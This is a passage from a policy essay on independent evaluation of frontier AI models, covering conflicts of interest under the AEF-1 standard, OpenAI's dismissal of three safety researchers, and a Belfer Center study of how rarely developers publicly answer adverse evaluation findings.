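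Charitable funding means assessors need no fee from the client, but it can bring other conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations. He finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It requires assessors to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them.

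To show what could go wrong, Bak-Coleman imagines an AI company's co-founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father, who was asked to invest in the company, pays for the new organisation through his charity. During an evaluation of the company, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace the shares he gave away.

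The example is deliberately absurd, and gaps in a rulebook don't prove that any evaluator has slanted a report. METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is some evidence that evaluators who want to be invited back can still be blunt. But most of the gaps would be easy to close. The forum could adopt a waiting period for people who have recently worked for the developer, as California has for registered auditors, and forbid evaluators from discussing jobs with a company while assessing it.

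A complete ban on hiring former employees of developers would be a mistake. Few people who have not worked at a frontier company know how it trains and monitors its models, and a team without that experience might be easy to mislead. It makes more sense to keep former employees from assessing their own past work and to have someone with a different background check their conclusions.

Bak-Coleman's most difficult objection is that an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited to examine the next model. Disclosure forms cannot remove that worry. The AI Evaluator Forum wants protection from interference by the companies, but a developer can always choose another evaluator and give an inoffensive reason. A legal right of access or assignment by a neutral body would help. The problem is smallest for open-weight models, which outsiders can test without permission.

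Government assessors don't depend on fees, but their employers have interests of their own. The NSA may want to use a model's hacking skills, and the American testing centre is supposed to compare American systems with foreign ones and resist foreign regulation. The centre's criticism of a Chinese model therefore deserves some of the same caution as a developer's praise for its own model. A finding that a Chinese model was safer than its American rivals would be more convincing, because the centre would have little reason to want that result. Agreement between assessors with opposing interests is valuable for the same reason.

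### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer can also affect an outside assessment through its employees, who decide how much to tell the assessor. This became a public dispute in October 2026 at OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press story by Chan (2026), reports that OpenAI announced the findings of an investigation into the three on 9 October. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

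The researchers disputed this account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak was told he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

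The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint about how the researchers handled information, even if they acted out of concern for safety. A company has to be able to discipline an employee who gives an outsider something that could help an attacker. OpenAI also kept working with METR and named it as one of its embedded assessors about five weeks later, which makes it less likely that the company simply objected to METR.

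But the dismissals could make future assessments worse, whatever the reason for them. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about their firing had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know how to avoid it, so the safest course is to answer an assessor's questions briefly and volunteer nothing. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing rules on what staff may tell assessors and naming someone who can quickly approve anything doubtful. This wouldn't require revealing personal details about the three cases.

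### Whether anyone acts on the findings

Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution after auditors' readings became more accurate. They had good reason to, because the regulator imposed its harshest penalties on factories far above the limit. Developers of large language models often face no comparable penalty when an outside assessor finds a problem.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper et al., Harvard's Belfer Center, November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks.

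The researchers judged that 179 of the findings met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86 per cent, they could find no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and explicitly connected it with the finding. The researchers found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

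These figures don't show that developers ignored 86 per cent of significant risks, because a company might fix a jailbreak without announcing it or crediting the person who found it. Britain's institute and its American counterpart have both privately reported problems that developers then fixed. But customers who read about a flaw usually can't find out whether it is still there, so a developer that wants outside testing to build trust in its models should disclose how it responded to the results.

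The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The last could easily happen if developers could advertise an outside assessment without having to answer its criticisms. CDT adds that there is little agreement on the key risks and that it is hard to predict how people will use a model. Even an honest assessor can therefore test for the wrong risks.

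The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs, based on those in industries such as food, medicine and transport. For example, a developer might have 30 days to answer a serious finding in writing, after which the assessor would repeat the test and publish the result. A developer could disagree with the assessor but would have to explain why. These procedures would cost far less than most assessments, and they could begin with the 154 findings that developers have not publicly answered.
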